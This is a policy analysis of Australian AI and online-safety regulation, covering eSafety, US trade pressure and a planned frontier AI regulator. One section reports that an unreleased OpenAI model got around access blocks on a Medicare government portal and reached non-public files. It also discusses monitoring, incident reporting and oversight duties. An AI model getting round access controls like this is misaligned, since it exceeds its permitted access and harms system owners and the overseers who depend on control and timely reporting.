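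The order in which countries got Mythos Preview doesn't suggest that Anthropic was punishing strict regulators. British banks got access first, although Britain has a tougher online safety regime than Australia had at the time. The EU, which regulates AI more heavily than either, got access in the same round as Australia. Britain may have come first because of London's large financial sector or its well-staffed government institute that tests frontier models. Australia's AI Safety Institute is much newer.

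Some Australians saw these limited releases mainly as a sign of weakness. *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (2026), a commentary in the Australian Financial Review, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were using fear to attract customers, and called for laws to make them disclose what they know. Marketing may have played a part, but a careful developer would also restrict a hacking tool. An Australian demand for equal access could make the tool less safe because more people would have it.

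eSafety has no power over any of this. Staged access can still affect its work, because ministers want local banks and power companies to have the strongest defensive tools, and the same ministers set eSafety's budget. A developer wouldn't need to threaten the regulator. It could tell the government that an unfriendly market might have to wait longer, and officials might then ask eSafety to be patient. American trade threats create a similar temptation. eSafety could protect itself by publishing the reasons whenever it drops or delays a major case, so that a favour would at least be visible.

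### How a regulator can reply

eSafety can begin by asking the company which duty it cannot meet, what compliance would cost and how many Australians would lose the service. Some threats will turn out to be a disagreement about wording. If the final Act kept the age-check section as Google described it, eSafety could explain before late 2027 what a private email or storage service has to do. Guidance has a limit, however. Users now have their own right to sue, and a promise by eSafety not to pursue Google wouldn't bind them. A formal exemption by the minister would give the company more certainty, if the Act allows one.

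When a company threatens to leave mainly because it fears the 5 per cent maximum penalty, eSafety could state in advance what it would ask a court to impose. It might seek small penalties against companies that assess their risks honestly and act on the results, and reserve the largest for companies that hide evidence or ignore repeated warnings. This would lower the risk for companies that comply without making it safer to ignore the duty. The promise would be fairly credible, because courts often accept a penalty that both sides have agreed, as in X's transparency case. But they don't have to, and in 2019 the Federal Court rejected the A$75 million penalty that Volkswagen had agreed with Australia's competition regulator and imposed A$125 million.

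A regulator's refusal to change anything works best when the company earns a lot locally and its rivals have already complied. Google met the first condition in 2021, and Microsoft's offer largely met the second. Against a frontier developer, eSafety would want to point to another assistant that already met the same duty and that Australians could switch to the next day. If no rival has complied, refusing to compromise is riskier, and the regulator should also consider whether its rule is practical.

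If the cost of compliance is real, more time may be a reasonable concession. A developer might get six extra months to build a safeguard into its model, provided it turned off the risky feature for Australian children in the meantime. eSafety would have to offer the same terms to every company, including those that had never complained, or companies would learn that threats bring delays.

Australia's willingness to let a company leave is credible when Australians would lose little, as with the nudify services, or when the withdrawal covers only the users at risk. It is much less convincing when the company supplies an assistant that hospitals and government departments use every day. The government could make it more convincing by requiring long notice in its contracts before a supplier leaves and having departments test their most important systems on a second supplier's model. The June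 shutdown is a weak test of how Australia would cope with losing a model that people had relied on for a year, because it affected models that were only days old.

eSafety should focus more on measuring late launches than on negotiating over them. It could record when each major AI product becomes available in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. New Zealand is a similar market without an equivalent duty of care, so if products regularly launch there on time and in Australia two months late, the Australian law is the likely cause. If they are late in both countries, the developers probably have other reasons. Ministers would then know, before a company told them, how long the law was delaying launches in Australia.

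## Dealing with US government pressure and working with other regulators

A developer that objects to an Australian rule can complain to Washington as well as threaten to leave. Most frontier developers are American, and the US government can respond with measures such as tariffs, visa bans and congressional subpoenas. In disputes involving American technology companies, it has put a tariff on Brazil and barred five Europeans from entering the US. Australia has mostly faced objections and threats, and there is little sign that they have weakened its online safety law.

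### Acts and threats

| Type of pressure | What the US has done | What Australia has faced |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Objected to digital laws in several countries | A formal submission and a public statement by the ambassador |
| Congress | Subpoenaed American companies and published reports | Two requests for Inman Grant to testify |
| Visas | Barred five Europeans in December 2025 | No known restriction |
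| Trade | Put a 25% tariff on Brazil in July 2026, partly over digital rules | Calls for an investigation |
| Shield laws | Introduced bills in Congress and in Wyoming | The same bills, which would cover any country |

The US government objected as soon as the duty of care draft came out. On 9 September 2026 a White House spokesperson, Kush Desai, said Trump had warned trading partners against "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*. The US embassy then lodged a submission. On 24 November, the day before the final vote, Ambassador David Brat took the objections to Communications Minister Anika Wells, according to ABC News' *Australia set to pass digital duty of care law* (2026).

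Congress pressed Inman Grant more personally. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked her to give a recorded interview about foreign censorship. She declined. On 30 December he asked again and wrote that the committee might have to consider "additional steps", according to the letters in the eSafety Commissioner's *Log 194 Document Set* (2026). Inman Grant was born in Seattle and holds US and Australian citizenship, and Jordan cited cases in which courts compelled Americans living abroad to testify.

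Neither letter was a subpoena, but the commissioner worried she might face charges, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands*. Jordan's argument about citizenship would not apply to a successor who isn't American. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) explains that Jordan will also lose the power to issue subpoenas in January, when Democrats take over the committee. The White House will keep its powers over trade and visas.

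The visa policy that the State Department announced in May 2025 targets, among others, foreign officials who demand that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*. eSafety's 2024 attempt to hide the bishop video worldwide fits that description, but an age check for Australian users does not.

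The five people barred that December were all Europeans, according to Michigan Public (2025). Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, was the only one who had been a regulator. Another, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. Regulators often depend on such groups for evidence, so a visa ban can weaken a case even if no one at the regulator is banned.

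In July 2026 a federal judge, James Boasberg, blocked the US government from enforcing the visa policy against researchers. *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* (Raymond, 2026) quotes him distinguishing people who simply work in content moderation from those who "wield foreign sovereign power". The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to Australian eSafety officials.

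### Tariffs over digital rules

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice that burdens American commerce and respond with tariffs. An investigation of Brazil began in July 2025 and ended a year later with a 25 per cent tariff that exempted some goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*. Brazil's treatment of American digital companies was one of six grounds. The others included ethanol tariffs and illegal deforestation, so it's impossible to say how much of the tariff was a response to digital rules.

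The American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime* puts the minimum length of a Section 301 case at 135 days. eSafety took 1,184 days to get from its notice to a court penalty against X, so Washington could investigate and impose a tariff long before an Australian court decided whether a company had broken the law.

The Australian measure most exposed to US pressure is the News Bargaining Incentive, which is a levy rather than a safety law. Passed by Parliament in August 2026, it charges large platforms 2.75 per cent of their local digital advertising revenue unless they strike deals with news publishers. NetChoice, an American technology lobby group, urged the USTR to open a case. *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026) reports that some Republicans called for retaliation against "loser country" Australia. Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino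 replied that the levy "would stack up" in an investigation because it applies regardless of a platform's country of origin, according to *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe* (Maguire, 2026).

In 2026 the USTR proposed tariffs of up to 12.5 per cent on Australia and dozens of other countries, but SBS reports that the stated reason was their failure to keep out goods made with forced labour. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also said in April that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks 'outcomes' on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026).

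Even an unlikely tariff can worry ministers. The United States imported about US$17 billion of goods from Australia in 2024. An extra tariff of 10 percentage points on all of it would raise about US$1.7 billion a year if trade stayed the same, and American importers would pass part of that cost to Australian exporters. eSafety's annual budget is about US$46 million. If a minister thought a case against an American company raised the chance of such a tariff by three percentage points, the expected duties would exceed that budget.

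### Bills to shield American companies

Jordan's letters cite a federal bill, the No Censors on our Shores Act, which would keep out foreign officials who suppress speech that the US Constitution protects. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

In 2026, Wyoming legislators introduced the GRANITE Act, which would let Americans sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship orders against them. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, had promoted the idea. The bill would probably matter less than the court's ruling on Ofcom's claim of immunity, because a state can't remove the immunity that federal law gives foreign governments. A ban on collecting foreign fines wouldn't change much either, because American courts already refuse to collect them.

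### The American argument and the Australian reply

The American case starts with free speech. Jordan argued that worldwide takedown orders restrict people outside Australia and set a precedent for other governments. Brat argued that the duty of care, with its "vaguely defined" harms and very large penalties, would push platforms to remove lawful speech. In its September submission, the embassy also objected to "rigid, one-size-fits-all platform design requirements", such as compulsory chronological feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

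The other complaint, made by Brat, is that the law would place disproportionate burdens on American companies "relative to competitors". American think tanks have added narrower objections. Johnson and Ambrose warned that the regulator's powers could threaten encryption, which keeps messages private from the company that carries them. In October 2025, AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* argued that there was little evidence of harm from chatbots in Australia and that the government was responding to anecdotes.

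Australian officials have mostly answered that Australia can make its own rules. Wells argued that a sovereign country has the right to protect its families, Stan reports. Albanese told Parliament that Australians could now decide what they see "rather than someone in the United States deciding". Inman Grant has said she carries out laws that Parliament wrote. In November 2026 she also rejected Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap's warnings about censorship (Stan, 2026, *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*).

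The free speech argument is strong against a worldwide order, and an Australian judge accepted much of it when he refused to extend the injunction over the bishop video. It is much weaker against a rule that changes what a chatbot does for a 14-year-old in Brisbane. The encryption objection matters less for chatbots than for messaging apps, because the company's servers normally have to read a message to answer it. AEI had a fair point about evidence in 2025. eSafety has since surveyed children about their use of AI, but the survey can't show how much harm chatbots cause.

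The complaint about cost is partly right. A maximum fine of 5 per cent of global revenue is about three years of Anthropic's estimated Australian revenue, but only 18 days of revenue for a company that earns everything in Australia. That gap affects any global company, including a Chinese one, but American companies dominate the market. Australia can point out that eSafety has also acted against British, Argentine and Emirati companies. It can also cite an American ruling from October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico US$25 billion for deceiving users about privacy. That ruling makes it harder to call an A$109 million fine extortion, although critics could still object that Americans should decide how to regulate American companies.

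### Whether the pressure has worked

The duty of care is the best test of US influence, because Washington objected to both the draft and the final version. The final version raised the maximum penalty and gave users a new right to sue. After Brat's call, Wells said of their disagreements that "we're ironing them out", but Parliament passed the bill the next day. Some other changes, such as excluding certain public interest material, addressed American concerns. But the Coalition had made similar complaints, and no published document attributes a change to the United States.

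A delay is easier to find. The government announced the news levy in December 2024 and meant it to apply from January 2025, but it didn't consult on the details until November 2025, after months of tariff talks with Washington. Parliament passed the levy in August 2026. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that ministers slowed down to avoid a trade dispute.

In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Two days later, and one day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. A tax is easier to give up than a child safety law, because a government can replace the money and few voters will miss the tax. But the case shows that a mid-sized country may give up a digital measure when it sells a large share of its exports to the United States. Australia sells far less there than Canada does.

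eSafety's enforcement record contains no similar retreat. It missed its mid-2026 target for deciding on action under the under-16 law, but the work was difficult and nobody has produced evidence of American influence. A private request to go slowly would leave few traces, so an outsider would have to look for a pattern. Of the five platforms that eSafety flagged in March, TikTok is the only one whose parent company isn't American. If eSafety sued TikTok and left Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube alone on similar evidence, that would be a reason for suspicion.

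### The promise to repeal the Act

A change of government in Canberra could weaken the duty of care more than a tariff threat could. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has called the Act "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the election due by May 2028, as McGuirk reports. His party shares the American concern that ministers and the regulator will decide what counts as harmful. American officials who dislike the law therefore have an ally in Australia and could wait for the election, which will fall within Trump's term ending in January 2029.

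Repeal would have to pass the Senate as well as the House. State senators elected in 2025 serve until mid-2031, so only about half the Senate will normally face voters in 2028, and a Coalition government could still need votes from other parties. Without those votes, it could cut eSafety's budget, appoint a less active Commissioner or exempt more services. These steps would not remove users' right to sue, so private claims might continue after the government lost interest in enforcement.

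A company that expects repeal will prefer changes it can easily reverse. It might rent an age-check tool for two years and put off rebuilding a product. eSafety can make waiting riskier by bringing an early case, since a later repeal would not normally cancel liability for earlier breaches.

### Working with other regulators

A country with a safety rule is harder to single out if nine others have the same rule, because a company gains less by defying one of them and Washington would have to threaten a much larger share of its own trade. In November 2022 eSafety joined the British, Irish and Fijian regulators in founding the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, and regulators from France, South Korea, South Africa and elsewhere joined later. The network has published shared principles and an index comparing its members' powers, which help regulators learn from each other, but it has no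 legal powers over companies or anyone else. The United States, where most frontier developers make their decisions, isn't a member because it has no equivalent regulator.

eSafety has fought its main court cases, against X and Telegram, alone. Privacy regulators offer a better example of a joint investigation. In 2020 the Australian and British privacy commissioners began investigating Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a facial recognition service. They gathered evidence together and then decided separately. In 2021 the Australian commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. The British commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in 2022, and the two sides were still litigating over jurisdiction in 2025. Australia's commissioner decided in 2024 that further action wasn't warranted,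 although Clearview had not publicly shown that it had deleted the images. Cooperation spared the regulators some duplicated work, but it could not force a company without local assets to obey.

Regulators have had more success when several apply pressure at once, even without planning it together. X restricted Grok's image editing worldwide in January 2026 while authorities in four places, including California, were acting against it. The episode suggests that several medium-sized threats in one week can achieve what one regulator could not. It also suggests that foreign regulators could work with US state attorneys general, who have their own powers over American companies and don't answer to the White House.

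Regulators that share evidence now risk Congress obtaining it. On 25 September 2025 Inman Grant spoke about enforcing online safety rules at a private Stanford University meeting that officials from the EU and Brazil also attended. Jordan's committee obtained the agenda and attendee list, and Jordan cited the meeting as evidence of a "global censorship regime". The committee also obtained eSafety's emails to American platforms, including a template for their public commitments to the under-16 law. In a report on Europe, it published correspondence that identified nearly 30 officials and campaigners, according to Jahangir and Jackson. Jordan's departure as chair reduces the immediate danger, but regulators should assume that Congress can obtain whatever they send to an American company.

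### One compliance effort for several countries

Matching rules may achieve more than joint cases because they lower the company's cost per resident covered. Suppose a safeguard costs US$20 million to build, plus US$2 million a year to run in each jurisdiction. If only Australia requires it, the first-year cost is US$22 million, or about 79 US cents per resident. If Britain and the EU accept the same safeguard, the total rises to US$26 million, but the cost per resident falls to about 5 cents. With that many people covered, the company may find it simpler to release the safeguard everywhere.

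Australia has already had some success by going first. Smalley reports that other governments have copied its under-16 account law, although each will write its own version. Biometric Update argues that platforms can tolerate losing Australian children but not having other countries follow. Companies therefore have a reason to fight the first law hard, but that reason weakens with each country that follows.

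Age checks are the best place to start cooperating. In November 2025 eSafety, Ofcom and the European Commission agreed to work together on them, and a common test of how often a tool wrongly passes a 14-year-old would be useful to all three. The regulators could also send companion services the same questions on the same day, so that each company wrote one set of answers and any contradictions were easy to spot. Rules about what a chatbot may tell adults would be much harder to match, because British, EU and Australian laws already differ and American objections are strongest when the speech is lawful.

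## Reaching how frontier models are developed and released

eSafety's powers start from a service that people in Australia use. In June 2026 a model that no Australian could use got into an Australian government website. The incident led the government to propose a second regulator, which would supervise how companies build, test and release their most advanced models.

### The Medicare portal incident

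On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines. It got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The Guardian reported that the model also reached three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese said the model obtained no personal details. The files held aggregated data, which has since become public.

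Australia learned of the incident in mid-September from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox. OpenAI had become aware of what its model had done in August, 44 to 74 days after the incident, and then took roughly two to six weeks to tell Australia.

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The document described the model's conduct as "mis-aligned", meaning it conflicted with what the developer intended. Days later the government ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

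The resulting report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, found that OpenAI was constructive after disclosing the incident, but that the timing and method of the disclosure were inadequate. In October OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee on AI that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. He also said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

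That monitoring is a change in how a frontier developer trains its models (level 4), and it is the closest Australia has come to bringing one about. No Australian law required it, and PM&C notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable incidents outside Australia. OpenAI therefore had other reasons to make the change, and Australia can't claim much of the credit.

### What existing law could do

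It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. When a reporter asked whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law, Prime Minister Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

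Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to data applies only to a person who intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. A model is not a legal person, and OpenAI has described the incident as unintentional. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute fault to a company through its managers or its culture, but that is hard when staff learned of the incident weeks later. Privacy law was little help because the files apparently contained no personal information. eSafety had no role because the model wasn't part of a service that Australians could use.

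The review therefore recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to stop them, and prosecutors don't have to prove that a manager knew about the bribe. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wanted to remove the argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

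Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But Australia has hardly tried, since the largest penalty a court has imposed under its online safety law is A$650,000, against X. Criminal liability has an enforcement problem too, because Australia could usually get an executive extradited from California only if the conduct was also a crime there.

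### The review's recommendations

The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Many ask officials to "consider" or "explore" an idea, and none creates a new duty for a company. The ones that bear most on developers are:

- **Contact with developers.** Officials would work with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia and explore placing staff inside frontier companies.
- **Local activity.** The government would keep encouraging these companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" over them.
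- **Reporting.** The government would consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour.
- **Protection for those who report.** The government would explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.
- **Criminal law.** Besides the new offence, officials would consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation.

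Much of the rest of the review concerns the government's own readiness. It found that incident procedures designed for malicious hackers didn't suit a case like this, and that agencies needed to share information sooner.

Protecting companies that report harm conflicts with prosecuting companies that fail to prevent it. A developer that expects its report to become the main evidence against it will take legal advice first, which can delay the report by weeks. Australia's cyber security law already limits how agencies may use what a hacked company tells them, and the review suggests copying that model. The simplest compromise would be to restrict the use of prompt reports in court and punish late reporting heavily.

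### Who would owe the duties

The government announced the regulator on the same day, with six duties for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. It promised "significant penalties" but gave no amounts.

Making the duties a condition of operating in the country solves part of the problem of reach, because Australian law could then cover a training run in Texas once the developer sells in Australia. But the law would have to state plainly that the duties apply overseas. In the bishop case, Justice Kennett declined to read a general clause about conduct abroad as authority for a worldwide order, and developers could make a similar argument against a duty that covers overseas laboratories.

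The bill will also need a sharper definition of frontier AI. The government describes it as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability, and a company could dispute whether its models fit that description for as long as X disputed its category. Europe and California count the computing operations used in training, which is easier to apply but goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with less computing.

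The word "operate" is just as important. OpenAI clearly operates in Australia, but a Chinese developer that posts a model for anyone to download may have no Australian customers, office or revenue, even if thousands of Australians run its model.

### What developers already owe elsewhere

Frontier developers already have similar duties in two places that matter far more to them. The EU AI Act puts extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

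California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above US$500 million, and allows penalties of up to US$1 million per violation.

| Australia's proposed duty | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 | What Australia would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Explain how the company protects unreleased models | Little |
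| Managing serious risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Follow a published plan, including for internal use | Little |
| Independent evaluation | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Access for Australian testers |
| Incident reporting | Report to the Commission within 2 to 15 days | Report to a state office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Reports to Australia, perhaps of smaller incidents |
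| Published frameworks | Give the Commission a framework and publish a summary where needed | Publish a framework | Almost nothing |
| Keeping up with new standards | Code and technical standards that change over time | Review the framework every year | Possibly rules found nowhere else |

Matching duties are cheap to obey. If a developer needed three more compliance staff at US$400,000 each, and spent another US$200,000 a year on engineers' time to help Australian testers, the total of US$1.4 million would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's estimated Australian revenue.

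Australia could reduce the cost further by asking developers for copies of whatever they send to regulators in the EU and California. The new regulator would get documents that much larger authorities had demanded and checked, and a developer would struggle to explain to a judge why it could not share documents it had already sent to others.

The overlap depends on the other laws staying in force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and if California's were struck down, European law would be the main law left to match.

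### Security controls

To enforce this duty, a regulator would need to know who can copy a model's files, what the model can reach on the internet during training and how fast staff notice when it misbehaves. None of that is visible from outside, so inspectors would need internal documents and interviews. An Australian official has no power to enter an office in San Francisco.

eSafety's closest experience is the under-16 law, for which Parliament had to give it new powers over internal records.

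Companies want to stop thieves from copying their models, so most will comply with that part anyway. In the June incident, by contrast, a model accessed a website it should not have, and nothing was stolen. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent this, because restricting a model's internet access can slow research, while the harm falls on the website's owner.

### Managing serious risks

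Companies would have to identify and manage the serious risks of their models. A regulator could easily check that a risk assessment exists, but challenging its conclusions would take specialists who can judge, for example, how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. eSafety will face a milder version of this problem when it starts reading the risk assessments that the duty of care requires, but it has no record to draw on yet.

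Changing how a model is developed or released is harder when the developer disagrees with the regulator. eSafety's remedies work because a chatbot that is blocked in Australia can't easily harm an Australian child. But blocking a model in Australia doesn't stop someone overseas from using it to attack an Australian hospital, and it would not have kept OpenAI's unreleased model out of the Medicare portal. For these risks, losing the Australian market is only a financial penalty, and losing one or two per cent of revenue would rarely be enough to change a developer's worldwide decisions.

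Most large American developers would probably send Australia the assessment they had written for Europe. If the regulator thought a model too dangerous to release, its objection would matter mainly if European or American officials shared it.

### Independent evaluation

Evaluators need access to a model before release, enough computing power to test it, secure premises and an agreement about what happens to their findings. White describes this testing as third-party evaluation in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, and officials told reporters that the AI Safety Institute would carry it out.

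eSafety has little to teach here, since its user testing needed only phones and test accounts. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities means trying to bring them out, often with the developer's safeguards switched off.

Developers already give this kind of access to the British and American government institutes without a legal duty. They would probably give Australia some too. But the depth and timing of the access matter more than the formal right to it, since a test that starts on release day can't affect the release.

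In October the parliamentary committee went further and proposed that the government place independent experts within leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. That would help with all the duties that are hard to check from outside. But a foreign official can work inside an American laboratory only with the consent of the company and, in effect, the US government. While the US order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic could not have given an Australian evaluator access to its two newest models without breaking American law.

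### Incident reporting

This reporting duty would add the most to existing law. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and Europe's requires serious harm of certain kinds. An incident in which a model copied aggregated health statistics probably meets neither definition, and a report under either law would have gone to another government.

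Enforcing a reporting duty requires a clear definition of a reportable incident, a deadline and a monitored contact address. The definition is the difficult part. If it covers every attempt by a model to open a blocked page, the regulator could get thousands of reports and miss the important one. If it requires harm to people, it excludes the June incident.

The deadline also does not speed up discovery. Had Australia required a report within three days of discovery, it would have heard from OpenAI in August or at the start of September, but the rule would not have shortened the six to ten weeks before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their models closely, and that requirement belongs with the security duty.

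Large companies usually answer eSafety's transparency notices, though sometimes late, but they know eSafety expects a reply. With incident reports, however, only the company may know that an incident happened. Government agencies could check for missing reports by searching their own logs for visits by AI agents that no developer had reported.

### Published frameworks

A framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all publish one, and California requires it, so Australia would be asking for documents that already exist. eSafety's nearest equivalent is its set of safety expectations, which companies must report on, and there too getting information published was easier than getting companies to improve.

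The companies write the frameworks and can weaken them. The duty would do more if it were illegal for a company to break its own framework. Australia may already have a partial remedy, since its consumer law bans misleading statements in trade. Google paid A$60 million over a misleading statement about location data. A developer that used a safety promise to sell a product and then quietly broke the promise could face a similar case.

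### Keeping up with new standards

The last duty would require companies to comply as the standards change. The regulator would need a way to write rules quickly and staff who could tell when a rule was out of date. eSafety's experience is discouraging, since the codes that cover chatbots took 20 months, long enough for a frontier developer to replace its models several times.

Acting quickly also carries legal risk. X persuaded a court that one eSafety standard did not apply to it. Compliance will depend mostly on what an update requires. Developers will follow an Australian update that matches a European one, but they are much more likely to dispute a rule that no other country has, or to comply with it only in Australia.

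The next table gives rough estimates of the chance that companies would comply in substance within two years of the duties starting. These estimates are judgements based on the overlap with other laws and on eSafety's record. The last column gives the estimated chance that Australia would notice a serious failure within a year.

| Duty | Large American developer complies | Foreign developer with downloads only complies | Australia notices a failure |
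|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | 75% | 10% | 20% |
| Managing serious risks | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Independent evaluation | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Incident reporting | 70% | 5% | 35% |
| Published frameworks | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| New standards | 50% | 5% | 60% |

The June incident was a failure of security controls and incident reporting, and Australia would struggle to check either. This is a strong argument for the new regulator to spend more of its initial budget on people who can inspect companies than on reading frameworks.

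### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes adopt one market's rule everywhere because running two versions costs more than obeying the stricter rule. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 because the EU often sets rules that the rest of the world follows. When European law required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide, so Australians got the new port without an Australian law.

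Bradford listed five conditions. The market must be large, and the regulator must have the skill and power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than to capital. The company must also find it impractical to vary its product or conduct between markets.

Australia's market is clearly too small to push developers into worldwide changes, and its new regulator has no expertise or track record yet. Australia can write strict rules, but if they only match Europe's, any worldwide change will be the result of Europe's rules. It helps that developers can't relocate their Australian users, but the training runs that the new duties target already take place in other countries.

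The outcome therefore depends on whether companies can act differently in different countries. After another European law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, Apple did not extend the change worldwide, because software settings can differ by country. Most of what eSafety regulates can also vary by country. Some of what a frontier regulator would regulate is harder to vary, like the charging port, since a developer trains a model once and protects one set of files.

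Developers can easily release a model later in one country than in others. Suppose Australia required a test before release that added a week. Anthropic's revenue is an estimated US$68 billion a year. If a new model raised that by 5 per cent, delaying the release everywhere for a week would cost about US$65 million, while delaying it only in Australia would cost about US$1 million. Anthropic would delay only the Australian release, and the test would not influence the model released elsewhere.

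Rules about training and security are harder to apply in one country alone, so it is more plausible that a developer would change its practices worldwide, but only if compliance is a small burden. A developer might well extend its monitoring of models in training to satisfy Australia, and that would cover all its training. It would not give up internet access in training to keep one per cent of its revenue.

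Australia's better chance of wider influence is to write the incident-reporting rule first and have other countries copy it. The review's terms of reference already mention work on common global standards for reporting. If several countries shared a near-miss rule, each would also learn about incidents in the others.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government put the institute inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and committed A$29.9 million to set it up. Even if the institute spent all of that in one year, its budget would be less than a quarter of that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

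By July 2026 the Australian institute had started testing frontier systems, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It had also set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, finished a project on the risks of many AI systems acting together, and joined an international network of similar institutes. The announcement did not give the institute's staff numbers or the terms on which companies let it use their models. Anthropic agreed in March to work with the institute, but the agreement is voluntary.

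As a rough estimate, if six developers each release four major models a year, the institute will have 24 models to test. If testing one model for one kind of danger takes four people three weeks, the institute needs six to seven full-time testers for each kind. Covering four kinds, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and manipulation, would take about 26 testers, not counting managers and the engineers who maintain the systems.

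Hiring experts will be difficult because they can earn much more at the companies they would test. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked about the government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Secondments from the companies would fill some posts quickly, but the regulator would need strict rules about who works on what to avoid conflicts of interest.

The institute's roles as a tester and as a source of evidence for the regulator may also conflict. Companies give testers voluntary access partly because the testers don't enforce the law. Once the regulator can penalise a company on the basis of the institute's findings, company lawyers will want to limit what testers see. A legal right of access helps, but it secures entry more reliably than it gets engineers to explain where the weak points are. Britain has avoided the problem so far by keeping its institute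 out of enforcement.

Australia could sensibly rely on British test results for most models and use its own testers where it has a particular interest, starting with how models behave around Australian government systems.

### The committee's report and the timetable

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence finished its final report before its 30 November deadline. The report makes more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator and payments to copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

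The committee also wants Australia to attract frontier training and attach conditions to it, as Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* describes. Its October letter said, for example, that security agencies should get early access to new models from any company that trains them in Australia. Training there would give the country a local connection it now lacks, with buildings, staff and contracts that a court could reach. But companies choose where to train, and each condition makes other countries more attractive. The approach works best if Australia offers something scarce, such as land and power for very large data centres.

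The regulator was still only a plan on 20 November, as EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported. The government plans to include the new duties in the AI standards bill that Albanese had promised for early 2027, but in its November announcement it set no date and promised more consultation first.

The duty of care took 78 days from draft to final vote and allows a year before its main obligations begin. On the same timetable, a bill introduced in March 2027 would pass around the middle of that year, and its duties would start in mid-2028, just after the next election is due.

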